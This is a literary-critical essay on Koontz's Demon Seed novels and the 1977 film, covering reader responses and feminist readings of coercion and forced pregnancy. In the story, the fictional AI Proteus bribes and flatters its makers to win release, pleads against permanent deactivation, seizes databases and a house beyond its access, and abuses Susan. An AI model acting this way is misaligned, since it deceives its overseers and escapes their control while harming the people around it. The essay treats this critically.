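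In a passage on Goodreads' *Demon Seed Quotes*, Proteus also argues, "I think; therefore, I feel," and claims that feeling creates needs and that its unmet needs torment it. In an extract printed with the British publisher's blurb, it complains that its makers hoped it would become conscious but hardly considered that it might then have needs and emotions. That criticism is fair, but the argument from thinking to needs is weaker. A mind might think without feeling deprived, and even a real need for a body would not entitle Proteus to use Susan's.

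Proteus then flatters Alex by offering to be Hercules if Alex will be its Prometheus. The laboratory calls its work the Prometheus Project, after the Titan who in Greek myth made the first man out of clay and stole fire for humanity. The compliment is muddled, because Hercules freed Prometheus from his chains, but here Proteus is the prisoner.

Proteus also offers Alex bribes. In return for restored access to the databanks it had spread into, it promises to end poverty, famine, war and disease. It says it will find the cause of ageing within three years and make the old young again, and will cure baldness, bad breath, constipation and dandruff. *Book Review*, an online review of the rewrite, compares these offers to the Devil's temptations. The review also mentions that Proteus had got into secret government databases and the home computers of the rich and famous, so it had no right to some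 of the access it wants back.

When the offers get no response, Proteus flies into a rage, calls people a plague on the planet and says it would like them all dead. It then says, "Please disregard my output immediately preceding these words." It explains the outburst first as an error, then as the work of an evil twin, and finally as a joke, adding that a sense of humour is a reliable sign of sanity. The first and last excuses contradict each other, because a joke would have been intentional.

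Proteus makes the same kind of excuse for hurting Susan. After using Shenk to hit her, it says that she drove it to this, and tells Alex, "you know how she is". It asks Alex to sympathise with its abuse while also accusing him of having abused her during their marriage, which it says it learned from her diary. *Analysis of 'Demon Seed'* suggests that Proteus may have invented this to make itself look better, while *Julie Christie bears the Demon Seed* treats it as fact.

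Proteus makes its most damaging remark quite calmly. While pleading for release, it considers which actresses and models might replace Susan, among them Winona Ryder, Gwyneth Paltrow and Halle Berry. The list reveals to anyone deciding whether to let it out what it would do next.

### A stronger Susan

Susan Harris is thirty-four, divorced from Alex, and well known in her own field, virtual reality. She has a small daytime staff and is alone at night. She hasn't had guests for some time and plans to have none in the coming year.

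Susan's father sexually abused her from the age of five until she was seventeen, according to TV Tropes. She has given his name, Alfred, to the voice-control system in her house, which has no will of its own and does what she says. She has also written a therapy program in which she becomes a child again and faces her father. She scripted the scenes so that she can defend herself as she couldn't then. She has never run one of them, which is based on his threat to kill her if she resisted.

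Proteus enters just after midnight through a terminal in the basement and silences the alarm, much as it does in the film. It reads Susan's diary on the house computer and decides that it loves her. It tries to charm Susan, who calls it "a talking waffle iron", by speaking in famous voices, including those of Tom Hanks and Fozzie Bear and later Tom Cruise and Sean Connery. It concedes that Hanks's cowboy doll from *Toy Story* might be unnerving.

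Proteus picks Susan for her house as well as her beauty and diary. It can spy on other people through their security systems, but hers is the only house it can fully control, and it admits that finding a woman there was a great stroke of luck. It had also considered Marilyn Monroe until it learned that she was dead.

Proteus plans for Susan to bear a child whose body it will enter. It will then become her lover and have more children with her, each a duplicate with Proteus's mind inside. Another Goodreads reader, who hated the rewrite, points out that this means founding a new race by repeatedly having sex with its own mother.

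### Is Shenk a living man?

Shenk replaces the pseudopods. He is a violent criminal with experimental brain implants meant to change his behaviour. Proteus takes control of him, breaks him out of prison and hides him in Susan's basement.

The Bedlam Files calls him a reanimated corpse, but the other accounts describe a living man. In passages that a Goodreads reader copied from the text, he has enjoyed using knives for years, and he grins and talks as he walks towards a victim. He also lusts after Susan, suffers from hunger and exhaustion, and dies when she cuts his throat. The mistake is understandable, because Proteus seldom lets him eat, sleep or wash, so he probably looks and smells half dead.

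Proteus assures Susan that it has Shenk under full control and that he will never hurt her. Then her major-domo, Fritz Arling, comes to the house, and Shenk kills him with a meat cleaver. TV Tropes says that Proteus has to allow Shenk this pleasure to keep him obedient, but also makes Susan watch, and then listen, as punishment. Proteus can't blame Shenk for his savagery without admitting that its promise to Susan was worthless, and it chose to let him loose in any case.

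Susan has more reason to grieve for Arling than the Susan of the 1973 novel had for the stalker Proteus crushed. Shenk's situation is also worse than Proteus makes it sound. He is a murderer but also a captive, and readers know him only through Proteus's narration, though Proteus starves him, moves his limbs and despises him for being dirty.

### Does Susan become pregnant?

Reviewers disagree about what Proteus does to Susan in the rewrite. The Bedlam Files says she gets through it "unmolested". *Julie Christie bears the Demon Seed* calls it a story of attempted rape. *plot differences between 1977 version* (2024), a question-and-answer post that repeats Wikipedia, says Proteus never explicitly rapes or molests her.

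*Analysis of 'Demon Seed'* shows in its chapter-by-chapter account that she does become pregnant. After Shenk knocks her unconscious, she lies on the basement floor for more than twenty minutes before Proteus has her tied to a bed. Proteus and Shenk later impregnate her with medical instruments. In chapter twenty-three she has been pregnant for four weeks and looks six months along. Koontz leaves out the sexual detail of the 1973 novel, so "explicitly" is fair. "Attempted" and "unmolested" are not, because Proteus forces a pregnancy on a woman who fights it, as it does in the other two versions.

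The baby goes into an incubator to finish growing. Proteus has added DNA from other species to make it superhuman, and it looks far less human than the girl in the film. When the baby is ready for Proteus to enter, Susan comes down to the basement and pretends to have accepted her role as Proteus's companion. Proteus believes her, but she has been studying the room and pulls all the plugs out of the wall before Proteus can send Shenk to stop her.

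The basement goes dark. Shenk still obeys Proteus, because his connection didn't depend on the plugs, but he can't see. Susan remembers where the surgical instruments are, feels her way to one and cuts his throat. As he falls, he knocks over the incubator and the child spills out. TV Tropes says that she kills the child too. By then Proteus has lost its last pair of eyes, so it asks Alex whether Susan is dead and hopes that the child has killed her.

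According to TV Tropes, running the scene in her therapy program that she had always avoided gives her the courage to fight. Her work may also help, since she makes convincing scenes for a living and fools Proteus with one.

### Adam Two, Proteus and Prometheus

According to *Book Review*, the makers' full name for Proteus is Adam Two, which TV Tropes shortens to Adam. In his 2010 essay, Koontz calls the machine Prometheus, which is actually the name of the project.

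"Two" may only be a version number, but it would also suit a machine that expects its child to save the world, because Christians traditionally call Christ the second Adam. The machine prefers the name Proteus, which is less reassuring. In the *Odyssey*, Proteus knows everything but answers questions only for someone who can hold on to him while he changes shape. The machine's makers also want answers from something they have to keep under control.

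### The unfinished sentence

By the end Proteus has stopped shouting. It says it is content to stay in its box until an opportunity arises, and it admits to some faults and is willing to correct them through therapy. While people decide what to do with it, Proteus doesn't think they will be so unreasonable as to deactivate it permanently. The text then breaks off mid-sentence.

The paperback stops in mid-sentence, which looks like a printer's mistake. So many readers thought their copies were missing text that booksellers received a one-page letter on Koontz's letterhead that explained the ending and confirmed that no text was missing. Collecting Koontz reports the number of shops that received the letter as unknown.

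If the break means that somebody has switched Proteus off, as TV Tropes assumes, its plea has failed. Nobody answers the plea or explains the decision. The reader has heard the same statement as Proteus's makers and has to decide whether they were right.

Proteus's makers were right not to release it, though its suffering may still be real. *Analysis of 'Demon Seed'* raises the question of whether Proteus truly feels buried alive or is only trying to manipulate Alex into giving it a terminal. Both could be true. Its first request looks easy to grant, because its makers could play it recordings of rain and music without connecting it to the outside. But Proteus soon wants the databanks back too. It also withholds its cures until it is free, although a machine that can dictate a whole novel could presumably dictate a treatment for something. Perhaps it needs the databanks to work one out, but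 then nobody can test the promise before letting it out.

### Why Koontz rewrote it

In his 2010 essay, which shares several passages with an afterword first printed in the 2009 paperback, Koontz gives a second reason for the rewrite besides the thinness of the 1973 novel. When he reread the book for Berkley's reissue, its technology, once state-of-the-art, had become antique. He rewrote it from first page to last and enjoyed doing so.

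Koontz had been rewriting other early novels too. He told Publishers Weekly that in 1994 he had meant only to spruce up *Invasion*, a 1973 science fiction thriller he had published under a pen name. His new opening was so much stronger that he couldn't use what followed, and he kept none of the original lines. He revised other reissues less drastically. No contract required this work, and nobody paid him extra for it. He admitted that ego was one motive, but said the old versions were "not quite adequate" and it wasn't right to charge readers eight dollars for them (*Demon Seed* cost $7.50).

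This is believable. Publishers Weekly says that the revised novels became bestsellers mainly because his name was on them, so he could have made money from plain reprints. But neither of the reasons in his essay explains the biggest cut, which removed the hypnosis, the nightly performances and Proteus's reports of Susan's orgasms. He had to give the computer the internet to modernise it, but he could have kept those scenes. By 1997 he was famous for optimistic thrillers, and a reasonable guess is that the scenes embarrassed him.

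The new technology has dated as well. Susan jokes that Proteus can't eat her liver through a modem. Proteus recommends Sandra Bullock in *Speed 2*, which opened only weeks before the rewrite came out.

### A comic utopian or a possessive man?

Koontz says in the essay that he revised the story with his tongue firmly in his cheek. He describes the computer as the ultimate intellectual, brilliant but without common sense, and therefore unintentionally funny. It has one Big Idea and will pursue a perfect future whatever the consequences. He compares it with "utopian intellectuals" from Marx and Freud to Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and thinks it couldn't kill even a tiny fraction as many people as a human with a utopian movement can.

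Freud is an odd name in that list, but the reading fits Proteus's plan for a new race. It also fits Proteus's promises, which range from immortality to a cure for dandruff, as if the two mattered equally. Koontz's comparison of death tolls is less convincing, because he gave this machine access to government secrets and a wish to see everyone dead.

The Bedlam Files thinks Koontz was apparently satirising men's attitudes to women, though it doesn't find the jokes funny. This reading explains more of what Proteus talks about, since someone with a single Big Idea probably wouldn't spend so much time on Winona Ryder or Susan's bare arms. A Goodreads reader who hated the rewrite asks why a superintelligence would look for the mother of a better humanity among film stars instead of scientists. That choice is hard to explain if Proteus is a utopian, but it makes sense if he is a satire of a man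 who thinks women exist to please him.

Proteus also insists that it is male. It argues that 96 per cent of the scientists and mathematicians on the project were men, who must have given its circuits a male bias, and that rebellion is mostly a male trait. Another Goodreads reader attributes its misogyny to learning about the world by studying men. Koontz's theory does not particularly require any of this, or the way Proteus blames Susan when it hits her.

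Both readings fit Proteus's plan for the future. It wants a world full of people who are all Proteus, with Susan as their mother and its lover. Proteus presents this as a gift to humanity, as Koontz's utopians might, but a very possessive man might wish for the same thing. Everyone Koontz names as a utopian is a man, though he doesn't remark on it.

### Did the rewrite improve the story?

*Julie Christie bears the Demon Seed* prefers the rewrite to the film. It praises Proteus's voice as dry, funny and obviously monstrous, and says Susan fights harder and smarter than she does on screen. TV Tropes also says she defies Proteus from the start.

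Other readers miss Susan's side of the story. One on Goodreads complains that she has become a minor character, although she is the one with reason to be afraid. Another, who read both novels, thinks the rewrite loses suspense because Proteus reveals its motives at once. Both complaints are fair. Koontz gave Susan a better part but had her captor narrate it. Proteus also repeats itself so often that several readers stopped caring about either character. One found the rewrite gripping only from page 221.

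But the single narrator makes the ending work. Proteus is so sure that Susan will come to love it that it can't tell her acting from surrender, and an alert reader may realise what she is doing before Proteus does. Chapters from her point of view would have either given the trick away or unfairly hidden it from the reader.

The Bedlam Files objects mainly to the loss of the 1973 novel's perversity. A Goodreads reader who admires both versions thinks the earlier one already satirised the way men abuse and objectify women, and that the rewrite weakened the effect. Much of the sexual strangeness has gone, but the rewrite still contains years of child abuse, a beating, a forced pregnancy and a murder that Susan has to watch. *Julie Christie bears the Demon Seed* finds Proteus creepier acting through a man than through robots.

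The main loss in the 1997 rewrite is the uncertainty that hypnosis created about Susan's mind in the 1973 novel. That uncertainty is more frightening than anything Shenk does with a cleaver. The rewrite also drops the claim that she enjoyed being raped, and is better without it. Koontz could have cut that claim and kept the uncertainty.

### "Friend of Man and Woman"

Koontz later wrote a sequel, the short story "Friend of Man and Woman". According to Collecting Koontz's *Friend of Man and Woman*, its copyright date is 2021. It first appeared in April 2022 at the end of an audiobook of the rewrite, and a print-on-demand edition followed in June, with the story on the last twenty-three pages. In its synopsis, the bookseller Blackwell's says only that "the technological terror continues".

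A Goodreads reader says it takes place several years later and has some new characters. *Analysis of ‘Demon Seed’* says that a male computer geek switches Proteus back on, and that Proteus calls this its resurrection and terrorises him. The people who cut Proteus off in mid-sentence evidently left it in a condition to be restarted.

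## How have feminist critics read the coercion?

Feminist critics have written mostly about the film. They agree that Proteus coerces Susan and that her husband's automated house makes this possible, but they disagree about whether Cammell's film condemns the rape or invites viewers to marvel at the result. Screen Slate (2022) calls the film artful social commentary. Isaacson, an English professor who writes about gender and horror, thinks it begins as a feminist film and then abandons the idea. Koontz's two novels have received much less feminist criticism, apart from Valerie Broege's essay on the first, and some of the arguments about the film don't apply well to them.

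### A child who counts for more than its mother

Stephen Bissette makes the argument about reproductive coercion in his 2020 book on *The Brood*, David Cronenberg's 1979 horror film. Collecting Koontz reproduces the passage. Nola Carveth, the film's mother, produces a brood of murderous children by herself, out of her own rage. Bissette finds something to admire in this because nobody else controls what she gives birth to. He contrasts her with women in other horror films of the period on whom a hostile male power imposes a monstrous birth. They include Susan Harris, Rosemary, Lenore Davis in *It's Alive* (1974), who has a killer mutant baby, and Karen Tandy in *The Manitou* (1978), whose body a dead shaman uses to come back to life.

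Bissette takes his main idea from the film scholar Andrew Scahill, who writes that the monster child "is afforded a personhood unavailable to the maternal body". In other words, people in these films treat the child as a person with a future and a claim on their help, and the mother as the place where it is growing. She is expendable whether she looks like a holy vessel or a polluted container. Bissette compares this with the way opponents of abortion regard a fetus.

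The end of the film supports him. Proteus's last instruction is about the baby, and Alex, who has just found out what his wife has been through, tries to protect the creature from her. The novels give even stronger evidence that Susan is expendable. In the 1973 novel, Proteus makes her pregnant again after she miscarries, and in the 1997 rewrite it considers which film stars could replace her.

It is harder to call the film's Susan a mere container, because Proteus needs her to love the child and bring it up. But this is another demand on her, hardly a sign of respect. In *Gynaehorror* (2014), Erin Harrington uses the title word for horror films about female sex, sexuality and reproduction. In the online magazine Strange Horizons, a review of her work argues that this kind of horror is far more evident in forced pregnancy than in voluntary abortion. Proteus's demand on Susan also fits the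 reviewer's point that women "are still expected to feel maternal", however monstrous the child may be.

A more serious objection is that the child has already been born when Alex and Susan fight over it. Someone could believe that Susan had every right to end the pregnancy and still try to stop her from killing what is in the incubator. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson drew this distinction in a 1971 essay defending abortion. She asked readers to imagine being kidnapped and waking up with their kidneys connected to a famous violinist, who would die if they disconnected him in the next nine months. Thomson thought they would be entitled to disconnect him, even though he had a right to life, because he had no right to use their bodies. If he survived, however, they would have no right to kill him.

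During the pregnancy, Susan is in almost exactly the position of Thomson's kidnapped reader, and only Proteus is there to tell her she must go through with it. By the time Alex arrives, the child no longer needs her body, so he isn't forcing his wife to stay pregnant. But the child he defends isn't quite an ordinary newborn, because it is still unfinished and attached to an artificial umbilical cord. Bissette's argument is therefore strongest for the twenty-eight days that the film hurries through. Applied to the last scene, it shows how little anyone cares about Susan but doesn't settle what Alex should have done.

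### Abortion law in 1973 and 2022

The United States Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in January 1973, five months before Bantam published the original novel. The court ruled that the Constitution protected a woman's right to end a pregnancy, and that states could ban abortion only once the fetus could survive outside the womb, with exceptions for the woman's life and health. It also ruled that the unborn were not included in the word "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment, which guarantees equal protection of the laws. Scahill's term "personhood" has had a legal meaning in the abortion debate ever since.

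Koontz wrote the novel in 1972, before *Roe*, so he can't have been responding to the decision, although Americans were already arguing about abortion. Cammell and his screenwriters worked after it, but the accounts of the production don't mention it. It would be wrong to read either version as a statement about *Roe*. Still, many of the first readers and viewers lived in a country where abortion had just become legal, and they would have known that Susan couldn't use that right while Proteus kept her from leaving the house or making a telephone call.

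The Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in June 2022, and by September about a dozen states had almost completely banned abortion, many without an exception for rape. Screen Slate's notice of the film appeared that month, when a New York cinema showed it in a series called "Pregnant with Fear". The notice describes "the fragility of bodily and reproductive autonomy under technological control". It doesn't mention the ruling, but it says that, apart from the cyborg child, the premise no longer seems so outlandish "in the year 2022".

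Screen Slate also says that technology is being "weaponized against people capable of being pregnant". It gives no example, but there was a prominent one that August, when newspapers reported that Meta had given a mother and daughter's private Facebook messages to Nebraska police investigating an illegal abortion. The case made it easier to see Proteus's cameras as part of the reproductive coercion and not just as a way to guard a prisoner.

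The comparison with abortion bans is imperfect. Proteus causes Susan's pregnancy and prevents her from ending it, while a ban only prevents a woman from ending hers. Legislators also pass bans openly and the public can vote them out, whereas Susan has no such recourse against Proteus. But these differences might be little comfort to a woman who became pregnant through rape and lives under a ban with no exception for it.

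Isaacson also links the story to a modern argument about sacrificing people for the future. She compares Proteus's remark about the 10,000 children with effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. She also mentions the Zizians, a small offshoot of the rationalist community. Prosecutors have charged some of its members with murder. Isaacson objects to people who are willing to sacrifice human lives for a vague, speculative future good.

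This is unfair to most effective altruists, who give money to charities and don't think good ends entitle them to harm people. But Isaacson is right about Proteus, since Susan has to suffer for the better world it vaguely promises. Isaacson also complains that the film treats this logic ambivalently and sometimes reverently. That complaint is debatable for the speech itself, which comes right after the trick with Amy and the doorbell.

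### Alex's house

According to Isaacson, Susan is living under male control before Proteus gets into the house. Alex installed the security devices without explaining to her how they work. The system stays when he moves out, so he still feels like the master of the home. He doesn't check on her because he thinks the house is secure. Proteus then takes his place and, as Isaacson puts it, makes visible the "psychological violence" that Susan has suffered all along as the wife of a calculating man.

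Isaacson pays particular attention to the kitchen, where nobody does much cooking. Proteus first uses it to treat Susan like a child, serving her a glass of milk before bed, and later to torture her. Isaacson sees the house as a modern version of the Gothic house, where the frightening side of marriage and motherhood comes out. She also cites A. Bowdoin Van Riper, who compares Susan with the depressed housewives in Betty Friedan's *The Feminine Mystique* and the women forced to bear children in Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*.

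Isaacson's historical evidence comes largely from two scholars. The sociologist Judy Wajcman argued in 1991 that household appliances had been a poor substitute for men doing their share of the housework. Men designed most of the appliances without looking closely at the work, and companies sold them in ways that kept housework the wife's job. Lynn Spigel, who studies the history of television and the home, found much the same in the "home of tomorrow" that companies had promoted since the 1940s. The companies promised that it would free housewives from chores, but they still assumed that housewives would be at home.

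Computer advertising followed a similar pattern. Liz Faber's 2013 dissertation on the voices of fictional computers, *From Star Trek to Siri*, cites a study of old sales brochures in which men appeared as managers and engineers while women typed. Men often stood behind the women, looking over their shoulders. In early advertisements for home computers, the husband used the computer to work out the household budget and the wife took a printed shopping list to the grocery store. In the film, Alex has his terminal in the basement and Susan has an electronic butler that makes the coffee.

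But none of this shows that Alex was violent, even psychologically. She Blogged by Night calls the couple's separation "frustratingly amicable". Alex works too much, and he quotes a statistic at his wife when she is upset, which is unkind and rather stupid. Isaacson acknowledges that the house does enough of the chores to leave Susan free to see patients at home. Until Proteus arrives, she can go out whenever she likes.

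A narrower version of the argument survives this objection. Alex never meant to imprison his wife, but he made it possible by deciding how the house would work and leaving her no reliable way to overrule it. While he alone gave the instructions, she could regard this as a convenience. When Proteus takes over, she discovers that she can't open the steel shutters or cut the power.

She Blogged by Night also points out that the husband in *Rosemary's Baby* knows what he is doing to his wife, while Alex has no idea. That makes Alex less guilty, but it doesn't weaken the argument about the house much, because part of Isaacson's complaint is that he never asked what his inventions might mean for the woman living with them.

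Faber's account of the film is harder to reconcile with Isaacson's. She sees Proteus as Alex's son, who begins as an obedient pupil and then takes his father's place by having a child with his wife. Freud's Oedipus complex, in which a boy desires his mother and sees his father as a rival, is an obvious model. For Faber, the frightening idea in the film is that a computer in the home would upset "the very foundation of domestic power structures". If she is right, Proteus takes Alex's power over Susan rather than extending it.

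Both accounts can be true, because Susan gains nothing when Alex loses control. Isaacson suggests that the film hardly treats her as a person, only as a mediator between two males, one human and one artificial. This would also explain why Alex, who ought to be furious with Proteus, ends up protecting its child. Faber's account fits the ending less well, because in a straightforward story of a son overthrowing his father, the son doesn't usually kill himself and leave the baby with the father.

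Faber also compares Proteus and Alfred with the computers that run houses in later films and television. Most of these later computers have female voices. In *Smart House*, a 1999 Disney television film, a motherless family's house computer learns to be a mother by watching 1950s television, becomes obsessed with the family and locks them in. Faber relates these later stories to anxiety about mothers who were no longer at home all day. She considers the male servant in *Demon Seed* an exception that preserves the traditional household, since Susan is still there for him to serve. The locked doors in *Smart House* suggest that an automated house can be frightening without representing a husband, although the threat in that film is excessive mothering rather than rape.

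Screen Slate connects the film to modern domestic abuse, arguing that its warning about men using technology "to control and abuse women" has become more urgent now that people have smart homes. The comparison is a good one because in many couples, one partner sets up the locks, cameras and thermostat and keeps the passwords. If they separate, that partner may still be able to remotely watch the other through the cameras, lock her out or make the house unbearably hot. Susan has recently separated from the man who installed her system, and Proteus does all of this to her, except that it locks her in rather than out.

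The main difference is that no man controls the technology in the film. A real abuser who turns up the heating is using a device, and turning it off or changing the password would stop him. In the film, the husband is at work and Proteus acts on its own plans. Cammell's film is therefore more useful for showing what this kind of abuse might feel like than for explaining who commits it.

The 1973 novel has no marriage for Proteus to continue. Broege's phrase "father-lover" suggests a different kind of male control, in which a machine makes itself indispensable by being kind. In the 1997 rewrite, Susan takes a small, probably satisfying revenge on her abusive father by naming an obedient house system after him. That revenge lasts until Proteus takes over the system and speaks to her through it.

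### Joining the woman to the machine

Christine Cornea, who thinks Proteus uses the galaxies to pacify Susan, returns to the film in a later chapter of *Science Fiction Cinema*. In a section whose title describes the female subject of science fiction as a "composite" being, she calls *Demon Seed* formative for many later films about such women. She also sees "shades of Demon Seed" in *Hardware*, a 1990 film in which the head of a military robot builds itself a new body, pins a woman to the floor and tries to impale her with a drill.

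The word "composite" describes Susan in the film between the medical tests and the birth, when her body is one component of a machine for producing a child. But she wants nothing to do with it, and she is still recognisably herself afterwards.

The film also links Susan and Proteus through images of eyes. McKenzie observes that the camera lingers on Christie's blue eyes much as it does on the blue glint in Proteus's lenses. By contrast, Alex's new spectacle lenses shatter while he is quarrelling with Susan, and Gabler breaks his glasses shortly before Proteus kills him. McKenzie takes these details to mean that Proteus, like Susan, acts from emotion, while the men who built it can't see properly because they care only about reason.

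This is a clever observation, but McKenzie mostly describes how Proteus becomes more human, and it doesn't follow that Susan becomes more like a machine. The obvious composite of human and machine is their daughter, whom Bissette ranks among the most striking "biomechanoid" beings in 1970s cinema. Faber finds her disturbing because Proteus's male voice, the one fixed thing about it, now comes out of a little girl, and calls Proteus "true gender fluidity".

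Some feminists have been hopeful about beings like Proteus's daughter. Donna Haraway's "A Cyborg Manifesto" (1985) welcomed the cyborg, part organism and part machine, because it didn't fit the old divisions between human and machine or between male and female. The girl crosses both boundaries, but she exists because Proteus raped her mother, which makes *Demon Seed* an awkward case for anyone who shares that hope.

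Claudia Springer's *Electronic Eros* (1996) studies sex and gender in films such as *RoboCop* and *The Terminator*, and Collecting Koontz lists it among books that discuss *Demon Seed*. Her publisher says she argues that electronic technology has inspired changes in some popular works, while others "stubbornly recycle conventions from the past". The film does a bit of both. Its child is a new kind of being with no settled sex, but Proteus still behaves like a domineering husband, and Susan's part in creating the future is to get pregnant. The 1997 rewrite is even more old-fashioned in this respect, although Koontz makes fun of Proteus for it.

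### Criticism or exploitation?

The 1973 novel condemns Proteus as a rapist but still uses the rape to excite readers, as when Proteus reports that Susan enjoyed herself. The film is harder to judge because Cammell replaces that claim with soothing pictures. The 1997 rewrite is the easiest to judge because its Proteus is so ridiculous that few readers will side with it.

Screen Slate praises Cammell for keeping the story rooted in Susan's perspective, as the 1973 novel does. Many scenes in the house do this, but not all. Scalar points to a scene in which Proteus watches her step out of the shower. The scene has almost no effect on the plot, and viewers share Proteus's "voyeuristic pleasure" because they see her through its cameras. Scalar compares it with scenes in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* in which the computer watches its designer with a woman.

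The stretched picture in the shower scene probably reminds viewers that they are spying, which one might cite in the scene's defense, but they can still enjoy looking. McKenzie thinks that viewers accept Proteus's point of view because the film has made Proteus seem so human. That would make the shots more troubling, because she believes the film leads the audience to see Susan as her captor does. She also notes that once Proteus is in control, Susan spends most of her time in white negligees.

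She Blogged by Night says sarcastically that Susan "just happens to like to be nude all the time". The blogger is plainly exaggerating, since Perry Stewart saw no nudity in the film. Either way, Susan's captor controls everything in her house, so she can't choose when anyone sees her undressed. It is fair to ask why the filmmakers chose to show so much of her.

In the 1973 novel, Koontz interrupts Proteus's narration with chapters for Susan. He gives her none in the 1997 rewrite and relies on readers to notice how absurd the narrator is. This works well when Proteus is boasting, but it tells readers very little about what Susan thinks.

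The film is less explicit than the 1973 novel, and Popshifter finds its assault scenes very unpleasant but not pornographic. Isaacson objects instead to the importance the film gives to looking, which she associates with male power. When Proteus tells Susan during the impregnation, "I can't touch but I can see," Isaacson takes this to mean that looking matters more than touch and intimacy, and she thinks the film endorses that view. McKenzie describes blue beams moving up and down Susan's body while Proteus says that its makers gave it eyes so that it could "watch the show", and Cammell then makes a spectacle of the scene for the audience too.

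Isaacson's complaint that the light show invites awe instead of anger is the most damaging criticism of the film. Cammell was right not to show the rape in detail, but he chose to make it the most beautiful sequence in the film. He could have cut to a locked door, or left out the romantic music, and viewers would still have understood what was happening.

Some viewers have found the film erotic. In an admiring column, Alexander calls it "a futuristic sex thriller" and describes Proteus "cooing like a microchip Casanova", though he also finds it frightening. Gary Arnold's 1977 review, which criticised Cammell for missing the story's satire, made a worse remark. She Blogged by Night quotes him as saying that Christie was unconvincing because people associate her with "girls who'll try anything once". This reflects Arnold's idea of Christie rather than anything in the film. Alexander's reaction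 is more telling because he understands that Susan is unwilling and still calls the film sexy.

The critics also disagree about how much Susan can do for herself. Little White Lies describes her as the film's positive force. She Blogged by Night says Christie is obviously strong, physically and psychologically, but the filmmakers don't let her use that strength. Susan has some good ideas for getting out, but the scenes are short and clumsily staged, and she never learns from a failed attempt and tries again. The blogger concludes that nobody making the film bothered to make her seem truly trapped.

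On this point the 1997 rewrite is clearly the best of the three. Its Susan studies the room, deceives Proteus and gets to the plugs before it can react. Readers of the 1973 novel disagree about whether she frees herself or is rescued. But a story can take a victim's side even if she doesn't escape. Many real captives never get the chance, and a film in which a capable woman did everything she could and lost would not be sexist. The problem with the 1977 film is that it doesn't show what Susan is thinking once she stops fighting.

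McKenzie gives Susan more power than this, but does so unfairly. She writes that Susan and Proteus are in a race to manipulate each other, and that neither is more moral. Her example is the scene with the carving knife and the doorbell, in which both make threats. But Susan threatens to harm herself because she has no other way to refuse a rape, while Proteus threatens a child to make her submit to one.

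The film is the only version in which Proteus has a child that survives the ending. Isaacson thinks the child's survival makes the rape look worthwhile in retrospect. She draws on the film scholar Vivian Sobchack, who argued that science fiction films of the 1960s and 1970s often responded to fathers' weakening authority with a child who was both powerful and lovable, such as the Star Child at the end of *2001*. In *Demon Seed*, the miraculous girl makes Alex a father again, to Susan's detriment.

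Isaacson compares the whole film to "Operation Margarine", an essay by the French critic Roland Barthes about an advertisement. The advertisement begins with people disgusted at the idea of cooking with margarine, then wins them over because it is cheap and useful. Barthes thought defenders of the army or the church used the same method, first admitting a few faults so people would then accept the institution. On this reading, the torture in the kitchen is the admission. It lets viewers be angry about the automated house and the husband who built it, before the film shows them something so wonderful that they forgive both.

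The argument depends a good deal on how the last scene makes a viewer feel. Isaacson hears wonder in the music and no fear or disgust. Popshifter calls Jerry Fielding's score as a whole "spine-chilling", and a girl speaking in her rapist father's voice isn't clearly a happy ending. Horror films also often end with the villain winning, as the Devil's followers do in *Rosemary's Baby*, and audiences don't usually take this as approval.

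Polanski keeps his camera on Rosemary as she goes to the cradle, so viewers see her horror and then her tenderness towards a child she never agreed to have. Cammell instead moves in on the little girl's eye until it fills the frame, leaving Susan out of the shot.
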